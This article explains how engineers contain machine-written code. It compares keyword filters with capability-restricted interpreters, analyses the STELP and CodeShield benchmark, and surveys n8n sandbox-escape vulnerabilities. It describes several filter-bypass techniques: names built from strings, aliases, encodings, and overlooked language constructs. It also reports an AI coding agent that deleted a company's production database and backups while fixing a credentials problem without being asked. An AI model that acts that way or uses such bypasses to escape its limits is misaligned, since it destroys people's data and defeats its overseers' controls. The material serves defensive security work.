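# Containing machine-written code with keyword filters and with capability-restricted interpreters

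## What a generated program can reach, and two ways to limit it

Generated code is a program that a language model writes and a computer runs with little or no human review. The program runs inside a host, which is the application that starts it and the machine underneath. Hosts usually have things worth protecting, such as files, passwords, database connections and internet access. Containing generated code means letting the program do its task while blocking its access to everything else on the host.

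Engineers mostly limit what a generated program can reach in two ways. They check the code before it runs and reject anything that looks dangerous, or they run it in an interpreter (the software that carries out a program's instructions) that leaves out dangerous operations. An escape occurs when the program still gains access to the host that the limit was meant to prevent.

### Why agents run code inside a host

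An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. In the older arrangement, it acts through tool calls. The model writes a structured request for one operation, the host performs it, and the result goes back into the model's input before the next request. This can use many tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* (2025) describes an agent that copies a meeting transcript from Google Drive into a Salesforce record. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect models to outside services.) The whole transcript passes through the model twice, which can add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting. If the model writes a short program to do the copying instead, the transcript can go from one service to the other without entering the model's input.

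Tool descriptions also use tokens. In Anthropic's illustration, loading only the descriptions a task needs cuts the count from 150,000 tokens to 2,000. Red Hat's *Code execution with MCP* (2026) reports a smaller cut in token overhead, 53%, using a server that offers the model a single tool for running Python. Red Hat's figure is probably the better guide because it comes from a comparison on identical tasks.

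Models also seem to be better at writing code than at making tool calls. *Code Mode* (Varda and Pai, 2025), which describes a system at the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, attributes this to training data, which includes code from millions of open-source projects but only a small, contrived set of tool calls. Code can also do things that are awkward in a list of requests, such as keeping an image in a variable for later or wrapping several steps in a function.

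The drawback of generated code is that it removes the limit set by a menu of tool calls. A model that can request five operations can cause only the effects of those five. A general-purpose language gives a program file access, network access and a large library, whether or not the task needs them. Anthropic warns that running generated code calls for a sandbox, resource limits and monitoring, none of which direct tool calls need. According to *Secure code execution* (2025), Hugging Face's documentation for the Python agent library smolagents, the library's code agent runs what the model writes in the user's own environment by default.

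### Three threats

The simplest threat is a model that makes a mistake, with no attacker involved. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to the founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* (2026), the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it deleted the data with a single call to the company's cloud provider. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* (2026) adds that the agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with credentials and tried to fix it without being asked. It used an access token that was meant for one narrow function but carried broad permissions. *STELP* (2026), a proposal for translating generated code into a safer form before running it,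 gives a more mundane example of a plan that calls an invented function and exhausts the machine's resources.

In prompt injection, text that a model reads steers it into acting for someone else. An agent browsing the web might open a page that contains instructions addressed to it, and then write a program that follows them. *Sandlock* (2026), which describes an operating-system sandbox for agents, separates this from the older problem of untrusted code because only data arrives from outside, and the agent's own model turns that data into a program. The attacker therefore chooses the goal but controls the code only indirectly.

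A deliberately hostile author has full control of the code. The author could be a model that someone has tampered with, or a stranger who uses a public agent to get their own program onto the host. Either can study the limit, look for gaps and try again after each failure. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) design for this case in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, assuming that the cloud-hosted model behind an agent may be cooperating fully with an attacker.

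A weak limit may not be enough even when the concern is mistakes rather than hostile authors. In the PocketOS incident, the agent hit an obstacle and found a way around it with no ill intent. A rejected program is a similar obstacle, because a model that gets an error message will normally rewrite the program until something works. Even a model with no ill intent can therefore end up probing a filter. Hugging Face rated the risk of plain model error as low in 2025, which looks optimistic now.

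### Checking the text, or changing what is there

A keyword filter rejects code whose text contains certain words or patterns. A syntax-tree filter first parses the code to identify its names, calls, strings and other parts, then rejects certain constructs or names. Either filter can use a blocklist, which forbids only what is listed, or an allowlist, which forbids everything not listed. A restricted interpreter lets the program use only chosen operations and objects. It leaves out most of the built-ins (functions and objects that need no import) that an ordinary interpreter provides.

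Suppose an accounting application asks a model for a program that prints the total of a monthly report. The host gives the program an object, `report`, which has a `total` of 1,250 and a link to its `owner`. The owner links to an `account`, which has an operation, `close`, that permanently closes the customer's account. The host forbids this operation, but it also provides `close` as a global name that any code in the application can use.

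The host's engineers begin with a keyword filter that rejects any program whose text contains "close". The filter stops a program that follows the links from the report to the account and calls `close` by name. But many languages let a program fetch part of an object by supplying its name as a string, and a program can build that string while it runs by joining two shorter pieces. The text then doesn't contain "close", so the filter lets the program through. The filter also rejects a harmless program that stores the nearest matching invoice in a variable named `closest`, because that name contains "close".

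Some of these errors can be fixed. Matching whole words would stop the filter from rejecting `closest`, but it would still reject a comment about the close of business. A filter that checks the syntax tree would ignore the comment too, but it would miss a name that the program builds only when it runs. To block such names, it would have to ban looking things up by string, along with every other operation that has the same effect. No check can determine what every possible program will do when it runs, so a filter has to either rely on guesses or ban whole constructs.

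Next the engineers delete the global name `close`. A program that uses the bare name now fails with an error, but the operation still exists, and a program can still reach it through `report`, `owner` and `account`.

Withholding the `report` object from the program does work. The host instead provides a single function, `get_total`, which returns the number 1,250. The program can call this function repeatedly and do arithmetic on the result. It can still assemble the word "close", but it has no object on which to look the word up. The variable `closest` causes no trouble, because the host doesn't search the program's text.

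### How a program may gain a capability

The repair with `get_total` is a small case of a general method. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro (2003) illustrate the contrast behind it with two Unix commands, `cp` and `cat`. `cp` receives two file names and copies one file to the other. A name doesn't give access to a file, so `cp` must open both files using the user's permissions, which requires the power to read and write any file the user might name. `cat` can make the same copy if the user redirects its input and output, because the shell then opens both files and passes them to `cat` already open. In Unix today, `cat` still runs with all of the user's power, but for this job it needs access only to those two open files.

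The power that `cp` relies on is called ambient authority, which code has merely because of where it runs. The open file that `cat` receives is a capability, a reference that identifies a resource and permits its use. In the object-capability model, the references between a program's objects are capabilities, so a program can use only the objects it holds references to.

Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, the doctoral thesis that set out the model, lists four ways to come by a reference. They reduce to three:

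- Creating it. If a program makes a new object, it holds a reference to that object. It can build into the object only references that it already had, so making things never opens a path to the host.
- Starting with it. The program may hold some references from the outset, either because they were in place at the start or because its creator built them in. In the example this is `get_total`.
- Being handed it. Some other object may pass a reference along, as an argument or as a returned result. Whatever does the passing must already hold both that reference and a reference to the recipient.

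A program cannot get a new reference by rearranging the ones it already holds. Miller summarizes this as "only connectivity begets connectivity", meaning that all access comes from earlier access. Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly (2010) state nearly the same bound in *Object Capabilities and Isolation of Untrusted Web Applications* and prove it for certain subsets of JavaScript.

Most languages do not follow these rules without changes. Miller names three features that a language has to give up. The first is forged references. C++ lets a program turn an integer into a pointer, so a program could in principle make up the address of the account. The second is shared variables that any code can reassign, which Java and Smalltalk both have. Another part of the application might leave the account in such a variable, and the generated program could pick it up there without being given it. The third is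 direct access to another object's private state. `get_total` has to hold a reference to the report to do its work, so a program that can read the function's private state can again reach `close` through the report.

Programs usually do that through reflection, the language features that let a running program inspect objects and follow links to their classes, functions or callers. Debuggers and testing tools depend on reflection, so it is hard to remove from an established language. Odersky and colleagues forbid it in agent code, along with unchecked type casts, which can prevent the compiler from tracking a capability. For a similar reason, *safeL4* (2026), an operating-system design built on the Rust language, requires all isolated code to stay within Rust's safe subset, where a program cannot forge references.

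The object-capability model is decades old but not widely used. In *Object-Capability as a Means of Permission and Authority in Software Systems*, Koepe (2019) attributes this to convenience, since global and static variables are common, especially in short scripts. Much of what agents write is also short scripts, but an agent's host can choose their language more easily than anyone can impose one on a team of human programmers.

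### The reachable set

These rules make it possible to say exactly what a limit has to achieve. Let S be the set of objects that a program starts with, and F the set of operations that it may perform, such as reading a part of an object, calling a function or adding numbers. The reachable set R contains every object that the program can obtain from S using F. Building it up one step at a time gives

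R₀ = S

Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ ∪ { f(x₁, …, xₙ) : f ∈ F and x₁, …, xₙ ∈ Rₖ }

R = R₀ ∪ R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …

In words, R is the smallest set that contains the starting objects and is closed under the permitted operations. If B is the set of forbidden objects, the limit holds when R and B share no objects and the trusted base works as specified. The trusted base is the code that must be free of exploitable faults for the limit to hold, and it always includes the interpreter.

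In the version of the example where the host hands over the report, S contains `report`, and F includes reading the parts of an object. The first step adds `total` and `owner`, the second adds `account`, and the third adds `close`, which is in B, so the limit fails. Suppose instead that S contains only `get_total`, and F consists of function calls, arithmetic and operations on text. The first step adds 1,250, and further steps add more numbers and strings without end, but never `close`. If F also includes a reflective operation that reveals what any object holds inside, functions included, the first step adds `report`, and `close` follows three steps later.

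Deleting the global name removed one element from S but left R unchanged, because the program could still reach `close` by another route. A keyword filter usually changes neither S nor F. It forbids some spellings of an operation, but the operation stays available if the filter accepts even one other spelling. A syntax-tree filter with a strict allowlist can shrink F if it excludes every way of reading an object's parts, and it then in effect defines a smaller language. The two approaches therefore overlap more than their names suggest, so it is useful to ask how any given product changes S and F.

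The calculation is deliberately pessimistic. Objects change while a program runs, so the calculation includes everything each operation might return at any moment, even though most programs will never touch most of what they could reach. Miller and Shapiro describe the result as a reliable "no" or else a "maybe". The "no" is the useful answer for containment because it holds for every program anyone could write, including hostile ones, without anyone having to read the code.

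The example's "no" depends on how `get_total` behaves, because it assumes that calling the function yields only a number. The links alone don't rule out that the function might hand over the report, since it holds a reference to it. Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission from authority. The program has permission to call `get_total`, and through it the authority to learn something about the report, an object it has no permission to touch. If the function also wrote to a log file, the program would have the authority to fill that log. So every function the host hands over becomes part of the trusted base, and somebody has to check it.

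Miller describes a small wrapper of this kind called a "caretaker", which forwards requests to an object until its owner disables it, so a host could withdraw access to the total once the task is over. Other wrappers let only certain requests through. A wrapper's author must also be careful about what it returns. If the task also required the owner's name, returning the `owner` object would reopen the path to the account, but returning the name as text would not. Miller's more thorough version, the membrane, wraps every capability that crosses the boundary in either direction.

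Miller counts text and numbers as data, and no rule about references can keep data from a program that can work it out. Passwords and access tokens are strings, so they are data too, and any program that holds one and has a network connection can use it for whatever the issuing service allows. Varda and Pai avoid this problem by keeping such strings out of the program's reach. In their system, the generated code has no general internet access and receives a live object for each service it may use. The supervising agent keeps the keys and adds them to each outgoing request. They say that the language model then cannot write code that leaks a key, which is true as long as none of those objects returns one.

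### What the bound leaves out

Restricting the reachable set does not stop a program from misusing access that the host meant to give. A program with a function for sending email can send the wrong email, or send the right one ten thousand times. Misuse that combines several actions is harder to foresee. Odersky and colleagues point out that an agent might read a secret in one step and send it away in a later one, with each step permitted on its own. Prompt injection is well suited to causing such misuse because the injected text only has to redirect a program that already has the access the attack needs.

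A program can also exhaust time or memory without using a forbidden object, for example by looping forever. A restricted interpreter can count operations and stop at a maximum, but a single permitted call may do an enormous amount of work. Hugging Face gives the example of a program that uses an innocuous image library to fill the disk with pictures. Outer isolation helps by enforcing limits outside the language, through a separate process, container or virtual machine. The operating system can then cap memory, processor time and disk space whatever the program does. Hugging Face advises that isolating execution from the local environment is the only secure way to run generated code.

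However, outer isolation is a poor substitute for control over objects. A container that holds the accounting application's database connection cannot easily distinguish a request for the total from a request to close the account, because both go out as traffic to the same database. *Sandlock* also notes that engineers must set a static policy before the agent decides what to run, although the safe choice often depends on details that exist only at run time.

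The bound does not cover leaks through timing. Miller and Shapiro set aside covert and side channels in a footnote. These channels carry information by means that the rules of the system do not describe. Suppose `get_total` takes longer when the report has more lines. A program that can read a clock can then estimate the number of lines, although no operation returned it. Removing the clock stops this leak, but a program can still finish quickly or slowly to signal a fact to someone outside who is timing it.

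## A pattern filter and a restricted interpreter tested on the same programs

In January 2026, researchers at the US bank Capital One reported running a filter and a restricted interpreter on the same 634 Python programs. Their paper, *STELP*, is named after the interpreter, the Secure Transpiler and Executor of LLM-Generated Programs. The filter was Meta's CodeShield, which compares code with a list of known dangerous patterns. STELP blocked all 470 unsafe programs, while CodeShield let about 150 of them through. Much of that gap may have nothing to do with what the programs could reach, so it may be weaker evidence for the restricted interpreter than it appears.

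### How STELP runs a program

Like an ordinary Python interpreter, STELP first parses the source text into a syntax tree. The line `x = 1 + 3`, for example, becomes an assignment with the name `x` on one side and an addition of two constants on the other. STELP then checks the tree against a permitted subset of Python's grammar, which the host's engineers choose for the task. They might allow imports in one application and forbid them in another. STELP rejects any program whose tree contains a construct outside the subset.

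So far this is a syntax-tree filter. Ordinary Python would then compile the whole accepted tree to bytecode and run that, whereas STELP walks through the tree and executes each statement itself. It uses a separate function for each kind of node and keeps track of variables as it goes. The function for calls checks each one against a list of permitted functions. STELP also counts loop iterations, limits how deeply functions can call one another, and sends calls to outside tools through a separate proxy service with timeouts and retries. It is in effect a small interpreter running on top of the ordinary one, and both belong to the trusted base.

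For the safety test, the researchers allowed about two dozen built-ins, such as `len` and `sorted`, and eight library modules, such as `math` and `random`. They capped each loop at 100,000 iterations and each program at 200 milliseconds. These settings reduce the objects a program starts with and the operations it may perform. However, a program can still read an object's attributes, and the permitted modules are ordinary Python objects with links to other objects. A program could therefore reach objects that are not on the allowed list.

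Because STELP checks a program as it runs, the program can also do part of its work before being stopped. In one example from the paper, a program searches Wikipedia, writes to a database and then tries to open a network connection. STELP blocks only the connection, after the search and the database write have finished. The program hasn't escaped, since each completed step was permitted, but it could leave the host with half-finished work. A filter that reads the whole program first either blocks all of it or lets all of it run.

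### The benchmark and the scores

The 164 safe programs are solutions from HumanEval, a widely used set of short programming problems. A typical problem is to check whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. To make the unsafe programs, the researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, to insert a particular fault into each solution. They used twelve classes of fault from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalog of software weaknesses. Human annotators removed the results that were incorrect or irrelevant, which left 470 programs. The researchers call the combined set InjectedHumanEval.

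*STELP* reports the results as rates. The counts below follow from them.

| | STELP | CodeShield |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe programs blocked | 1.00 (470 of 470) | 0.68 (about 320 of 470) |
| Safe programs allowed | 0.981 (161 of 164) | 0.93 (152 or 153 of 164) |

CodeShield did worse than STELP on both measures. It let through about 150 unsafe programs, and it refused 11 or 12 safe programs where STELP refused three.

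A system can score perfectly on 470 programs and still have a true failure rate above zero. If it misses a fraction p of unsafe programs, and the programs are independent samples, its chance of catching all 470 is (1 − p)⁴⁷⁰. For a system that misses one unsafe program in 160, this chance is about 5%. That miss rate would matter on a host that runs many thousands of generated programs.

The researchers measured the added running time on 262 programs from another dataset, running each 30 times. The median increase was 0.19 milliseconds. The mean was 4.93 milliseconds because a few programs slowed down far more, the worst by 520 milliseconds, which is longer than the 200 milliseconds the safety test allowed for a whole program. STELP adds a little time to every statement, about 0.05 milliseconds for an assignment and 0.11 for a `while` loop, so the delay grows with the amount of work a program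 does. A filter reads the text once, so its delay doesn't depend on how long the program runs. According to the documentation for Meta's *CodeShield*, a typical scan takes under 70 milliseconds, though the tenth of inputs that need a closer look can take over 300. STELP probably adds less time than CodeShield to short scripts that mostly call tools, and much more to long calculations.

STELP also gave the same output as ordinary Python on all 361 programs the researchers tried. But they had chosen those programs because the permitted grammar could handle them, so the result shows only that STELP runs permitted programs correctly.

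When STELP stops a program, a second language model turns the error log into plain-English advice, and the model that wrote the program tries again. This repaired 90.2% of the programs in fewer than two retries, while 8% took more than ten. The loop is useful when the model breaks a rule by mistake and only needs to be told what is allowed. A hostile author could use the same messages to learn what STELP detects.

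The paper reports no separate test of whether the repaired programs still solved their problems, or whether they were safe by any standard other than STELP's. Such a test would be useful, given the results of *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026). That study gave models warnings from static analyzers, which examine code without running it. In all 12 comparisons on one benchmark, this significantly increased the share of working programs that raised no warnings, but an independent judge of security found a significant gain in only two. The models also tended to follow warnings that contradicted the task. In 79 of 83 cases, they removed a network setting that the specification required, although the prompt told them to give the task priority.

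### Where the gap comes from

The Capital One team built both the system and the benchmark, and it chose STELP's settings using the programs in the test. The team started with the fewest permissions that let the safe programs run, then made small adjustments. The 0.981 on safe programs was therefore close to guaranteed. A better test would use one set of programs to choose the permissions and another to measure the result.

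This choice also made the unsafe programs easy to block. HumanEval problems are exercises with numbers, strings and lists. They don't require opening files or fetching web pages, so the researchers could forbid both entirely. An agent that does someone's accounts needs to read files, so its engineers would have to allow some file access while preventing misuse. According to *STELP*'s own comparison, CodeShield has no setting for a list of permitted functions, so nobody could have tailored it to HumanEval in the same way.

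The paper gives the reason for each of STELP's 470 blocks:

- 338 programs used a function, import or construct that wasn't on the permitted lists.
- 70 contained a loop written as `while True`, which STELP rejects outright.
- 32 hit a limit on running time, call depth or loop nesting.
- 30 ended in an ordinary program error, such as a division by zero.

Only the 338 clearly result from an allowlist. The rule against `while True` is a blocklist pattern, much like CodeShield's rules, and any host can put a time limit on a process. Ordinary Python would presumably have stopped at most of the 30 errors too, and some of those programs might have continued if the researchers had not told Llama to leave out error handling. CodeShield never runs a program, so crashes and timeouts are not counted in its favor.

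The last three groups contain 132 programs in total, and STELP's lead over CodeShield is about 150. The paper doesn't list the programs CodeShield missed, so they may not be the same ones. Still, CodeShield with an ordinary time limit would probably have closed part of the gap.

The classes of fault raise a similar doubt. Only 199 of the unsafe programs have faults that directly affect what a program can reach, such as running text as code, loading untrusted data or opening protected files. Another 201 tie up resources through faults such as endless loops, deadlocks and files left open. The remaining 70 contain ordinary bugs, such as writing past the end of a list. In C, that bug can corrupt memory and give an attacker control, but in Python it only causes an error. Forgetting to close a file doesn't by itself let a program escape either. STELP probably blocked the programs that left files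 open because `open` wasn't on its list, and would have blocked them even if they had closed the file.

*STELP* doesn't break CodeShield's score down by class. CodeShield blocked about 320 programs in total, a rate of 0.68. These could include all 199 programs that concern reach, which matter most for containment, or only 49 of them if it blocked all 271 of the others. It could therefore have missed anywhere from none to about 150 of those 199.

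The paper's description of CodeShield's coverage doesn't explain most of the blocks. It lists only two of the twelve classes, which contain 80 programs, so at least 240 of the blocks came from classes that CodeShield supposedly doesn't cover. A rule against `exec`, a built-in that runs text as code, probably explains some of these. The examples for two more classes also use `exec`, and such a rule would catch them whatever their label. But those classes add only 84 programs, so about 156 blocks remain unexplained.

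Finally, neither system faced an adaptive attacker. Llama wasn't trying to evade them and didn't see which programs they blocked. Its prompt asked for basic Python that a parser could easily read, with comments explaining the code. CodeShield's misses were therefore mostly undisguised faults that its rules didn't cover. STELP's perfect score was also on undisguised programs, so it doesn't show whether a determined author could bypass STELP through attribute access. The benchmark is most relevant to a model that writes bad code by accident, although a model inserted these faults on request.

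### What Meta built CodeShield to find

Meta released CodeShield alongside its Llama 3 models. The tool checks code using regular expressions, which describe patterns in the text, and rules for the Semgrep analyzer, which describe patterns in the syntax. Meta says the tool covers more than 50 CWE weaknesses across eight programming languages.

Most of this is meant to make code more secure rather than to contain it. According to the package description on PyPI, the public index of Python software, models often write insecure code inadvertently, and CodeShield should catch it before it enters a codebase. In a tutorial from Meta, CodeShield blocks a program for using MD5, an outdated function for computing fingerprints of data. Using MD5 can seriously weaken a password system, but it gives a program no access to the host. STELP's settings, by contrast, permitted Python's hashing library, presumably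 because one of the safe programs needed it.

The researchers tested CodeShield on a job that was at least partly within its advertised purpose. An overview from Meta also promised "code interpreter abuse prevention" and "secure command execution". The current documentation lists malicious code from prompt injection among the risks that CodeShield and other scanners address together. An engineer who read this could reasonably have put CodeShield in front of an interpreter.

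Similar tools have trouble even finding insecure code. Lunghi and colleagues ran Semgrep and another analyzer, Bandit, on working Python programs written by three language models. On one benchmark, between 62% and 87% of the programs failed a security test, depending on the model, and the analyzers flagged at most 5.6% of those insecure programs. Many of the weaknesses had no recognizable syntax for a rule to match. On another benchmark, whose creators had selected tasks that trigger warnings, the analyzers caught 80% to 94% of the insecure programs but also flagged most of the secure ones, and between 39% and 52% of the flagged programs were safe. These results are only indirect evidence about CodeShield, because they are for Semgrep's general security rules rather than CodeShield's own. But they suggest that the 0.68 is partly due to how blatant the inserted faults were.

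### Why no filter can be exact

Better rules would catch more of the unsafe programs, but no set of rules can make a filter exact. This follows from a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, which states that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program's behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Behavior means what a program does when it runs, including its calls to the host. For example, a filter can easily check whether a program's text contains the word "close", but it cannot decide for every program whether running it will ever close the customer's account.

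An exact filter, one that always finishes and correctly determines whether a program would call `close`, can't exist. For any program P that only does calculations, we can write a second program, Q, that runs P and then calls `close`. Q calls `close` if and only if P finishes, so an exact filter's result for Q would reveal whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

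A filter is sound if it accepts no program that would do something forbidden, and complete if it accepts every program that would not. Rice's theorem implies that no filter that always gives an answer can be both sound and complete for a property like calling `close`. The theorem still allows a sound filter that rejects some permitted programs.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a filter that rejects everything is sound. A more useful filter might accept only programs made of arithmetic and calls to `get_total` from the accounting example. These programs can't close the account as long as `get_total` returns only a number. The filter would reject many harmless programs, including one that mentions `close` in a branch that never runs, but it wouldn't need to work out which branches run.

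Many static analyzers similarly accept some false alarms to avoid missing real problems. In an example from *ZeroFalse* (2025), an analyzer raises an alarm because it finds a possible path from a user's input to a database query, even though the program's logic makes the alarm false. Such an analyzer is still unsound if its rules omit some dangerous operations.

Rice's theorem is therefore a poor explanation for the 150 programs that CodeShield missed. CodeShield accepts whatever its rules don't forbid, so it misses programs when it lacks the rules to catch them. A blocklist can be sound only if it covers every way a program could produce a forbidden effect.

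STELP partly avoids the theorem by checking each call just before it happens, so it doesn't have to predict whether a program will ever call a forbidden function. It can also stop a program after 200 milliseconds, so it doesn't have to determine whether the program would run forever. The drawback is that it sometimes stops a program halfway or refuses a harmless one that is slow.

Whether a list of permitted constructs is sound also depends on what those constructs do. In Python, an object's class can define what the plus sign means, so an addition may run arbitrary code. Allowing addition is safe only if every object the program can reach handles it safely. A filter that checks only grammar can't establish that, and its designers also have to know which objects the host provides.

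### What text, patterns and parsed code each miss

A program can also hide the call without joining pieces of text to make "close", as in the accounting example. It can use an alias, which is a second name for the same function. The program might create one by assigning `close` to a variable called `finish`, or the host might already offer the function under another name. The program can also use an encoding, which stores the name, or a whole piece of code, in a form that the program decodes when it runs.

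The table compares a keyword filter that matches "close" anywhere, a text pattern that matches "close" followed by an opening parenthesis, and a syntax-tree filter that rejects any use of the name `close`.

| How the program refers to `close` | Keyword in the text | Call pattern in the text | Name in the parsed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alias created in the program | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Alias that the host already provides | Missed | Missed | Missed |
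| Unusual characters that the language treats as the same letters | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Encoded name or code | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Name computed at run time | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The call pattern misses the first alias because the program writes the call as `finish`. It raises fewer false alarms than the keyword, though, because it ignores a comment about the close of business. Parsing helps with unusual characters because the parser converts certain typographic variants of a letter to the ordinary letter, as Python does when it reads a name. The filter therefore checks the name that Python will use.

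Parsing doesn't help much with encoded or computed names, which appear in the syntax tree only as strings and operations on them. More advanced analyzers such as CodeQL, which Lunghi and colleagues contrast with Bandit and Semgrep, follow data as it moves through a program. Such an analyzer might work out that two fixed strings join to make "close", but it can't if the program fetches one of them from a web page after the check.

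The alternative is again the sound but strict approach of banning every operation that looks things up by string or runs text as code. Established languages have many such operations, which is one reason deployed filters need repeated fixes.

Disguised calls are easier for an interpreter to catch if it checks calls as they happen. By then, an alias, a decoded string and a computed name have all led to the same function object, which the interpreter can compare with its list. It must check the object rather than the name written in the call, because a name check could miss an alias just as a text pattern could.

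### Command lists in coding agents

Coding agents have the same problem with shell commands. Users can often list commands that an agent may run without asking and others that it must not run, but vendors warn against treating these lists as firm limits. Anthropic explains that a deny rule in its coding agent, Claude Code, matches the text of a command and misses the same program invoked in a different form. Visual Studio Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* calls automatic approval of terminal commands "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary", partly because obfuscated commands can evade it. Cursor did not consider its allowlist a security control in 2025, and a later copy of its documentation at Tech Dev Notes (2026) describes a wider set of approval modes as best-effort guardrails. Parsing errors have also let commands get past Claude Code's check for read-only operations,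 according to two official records, MITRE's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) and OSV's *GHSA-7mv8-j34q-vp7q* (2025). One flaw allowed arbitrary code to run, which Anthropic fixed in version 1.0.93, and the other allowed writing to arbitrary files on the host. Gemini CLI's *Shell tool (`run_shell_command`)* marks the original blocklist setting in Google's coding agent as deprecated in favor of a policy engine, though the new rules can still match a command's opening text or a regular expression. For a firmer limit, both Anthropic and Visual Studio Code recommend a sandbox. In Claude Code's sandbox, according to Anthropic, the operating system restricts which files and network domains a command and any process it starts can reach.

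## n8n: a filter on parsed code and its repeated repairs

Nobody tried to defeat STELP or CodeShield in Capital One's comparison, but security researchers have repeatedly attacked the filters in n8n and published their findings. n8n is an open-source product for automating office work. A user builds a workflow by linking steps called nodes. For example, one node might receive a web form, the next score the sales lead, and a third post a message to Slack. Many companies also run AI agents in n8n. According to Cohen's *n8n Sandbox Escape* (2026), an n8n server therefore often stores keys for model providers, cloud accounts and databases.

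Code enters n8n in two main ways. Almost any field of a node can hold an expression, a snippet of JavaScript that n8n runs on its server, for example to lowercase an email address. A Code node holds a longer program in JavaScript or Python. A model may write either. n8n's *Expressions versus data nodes* also lists an AI Transform node, which generates code from a user's description. In the published attacks, researchers chose the code, so they are evidence about hostile authors more than about models that make mistakes.

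### How the two filters work

n8n runs an expression by handing its text to a JavaScript function that turns text into live code. Nehorai (2026), in *Achieving Remote Code Execution on n8n Via Sandbox Escape*, describes the precautions around this step. n8n first replaces dangerous global objects with empty or reduced versions, and a text pattern rejects one especially dangerous property name. It then parses the expression and applies three rules to the syntax tree. One rewrites functions so that they can't pick up the server's global object. Another refuses a blocklist of property names that lead into the language's internals, and the last reserves the dollar sign for workflow data.

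The Python filter also works on parsed code. It has an allowlist for imports, empty by default, and a blocklist of 22 built-ins, including `open`, `eval` and `getattr`. The program then runs in ordinary Python with the denied built-ins removed. Both filters therefore remove some starting objects and some operations, but the remaining objects are ordinary ones, with all their usual links to other objects.

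### The public records

A CVE is a numbered entry in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities, and CVSS is the usual scale for their severity, from 0 to 10. The first table covers Python in the Code node. Its oldest entry concerns Pyodide, a build of Python that runs inside a JavaScript program. According to n8n's *v2.0 Breaking changes*, n8n replaced Pyodide in version 2.0 with native Python behind the filter described above.

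| Python record | Published | Severity | Fault | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68668 | Dec 26, 2025 | 9.9 | Open bridge from Python to JavaScript | 2.0.0 |
| CVE-2026-0863 | Jan 18, 2026 | 8.5 or 9.9 | Objects exposed through formatting and errors | 1.123.14, 2.3.5, 2.4.2 |
| CVE-2026-25115 | Feb 4, 2026 | 10 | No details | 2.4.8 |
| CVE-2026-27494 | Feb 25, 2026 | 7.1 or 9.9 | Too much left among the built-ins | 1.123.22, 2.9.3, 2.10.1 |
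| CVE-2026-42234 | May 4, 2026 | 7.1 or 7.5 | Code injection, no details | 1.123.32, 2.17.4, 2.18.1 |
| CVE-2026-49444 | June 16, 2026 | 7.1 or 8.5 | Poor input validation, no details | 1.123.48, 2.21.8, 2.22.4 |
| CVE-2026-56777 | June 30, 2026 | 5.0 or 5.3 | Bypass of the syntax-tree check | 2.25.7, 2.26.2 |

The second table covers the expression filter, including escapes that came to light after the last Python record.

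| Expression record | Published | Severity | Fault | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68613 | Dec 19, 2025 | 9.9 | Weak isolation from the server's runtime | 1.120.4, 1.121.1, 1.122.0 |
| CVE-2026-1470 | Jan 27, 2026 | 9.9 | Unchecked `with` statement | 1.123.17, 2.4.5, 2.5.1 |
| CVE-2026-25049 | Feb 4, 2026 | 10 | Unchecked ways to reach a property | 1.123.17, 2.5.2 |
| CVE-2026-27577 | Feb 25, 2026 | 9.4 | A host object passed through unchanged | February 2026 releases |
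| CVE-2026-65591 | July 22, 2026 | 8.9 | Faulty check on computed property names | 1.123.64, 2.29.8, 2.30.1 |
| CVE-2026-72765 | July 22, 2026 | 8.7 or 8.8 | Unchecked form of function | 2.31.5, 2.32.1 |
| CVE-2026-85169 | July to September 2026, judging by version numbers | None given | Helper function returned a host object | 1.123.73, 2.35.4, 2.36.2 |
| CVE-2026-86076 | Sept 8, 2026 | 8.7 | Code could replace the sanitizer | 1.123.76, 2.37.7, 2.38.2 |
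| CVE-2026-86083 | Sept 8, 2026 | 7.7 | Code could alter a shared built-in | 1.123.76, 2.37.7, 2.38.2 |

The scores are inexact and can vary with the assessor and the version of the scale. GCVE's *CVE-2026-0863* (2026) gives both an 8.5 from JFrog, the security company that found the flaw, and a 9.9 from NVD, the US National Vulnerability Database. The scores differ only because JFrog judged the attack difficult and NVD judged it easy. For CVE-2026-27494, OSV's *GHSA-mmgg-m5j7-f83h* (2026) lists 9.9 on version 3 of the scale and 7.1 on version 4. The 9.9 is based on an attacker being able to read, change and disable everything, and the 7.1 on reading alone. The 10 for CVE-2026-25115 comes from a security vendor's page, Averlon's *CVE-2026-25115*.

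### What went wrong

In most of the expression faults, the filter didn't check one way of writing an operation. In CVE-2026-1470, the filter blocked a dangerous name when it appeared as a property of an object. It didn't account for `with`, an old and discouraged JavaScript statement that changes where a program looks up names, so the same name could pass as an ordinary variable. In CVE-2026-25049 and CVE-2026-72765, the filter likewise covered the common ways of writing something and missed a less common one.

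CVE-2026-0863 exposed an object through formatting and error handling. Python's text formatting can look inside an object, but it returns only text, which a program can't use to act on the object. Since Python 3.10, however, some errors carry a reference to the object involved. Nehorai presents this as a case of a changing language undermining a filter. That explanation seems too generous, because Python 3.10 came out in 2021 and n8n made native Python standard only in late 2025. The filters failed to block features that already existed, including the far older `with` statement.

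In both CVE-2026-27494 and CVE-2025-68668, a program could reach the host through objects available to it from the start. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27494 Detail*, the filter didn't sufficiently restrict certain built-in Python objects, and a program could use them to read files or run code on the host. BeyondMachines traces CVE-2025-68668 to Pyodide's bridge, which gave Python programs direct access to the internals of Node.js, the JavaScript runtime underneath n8n.

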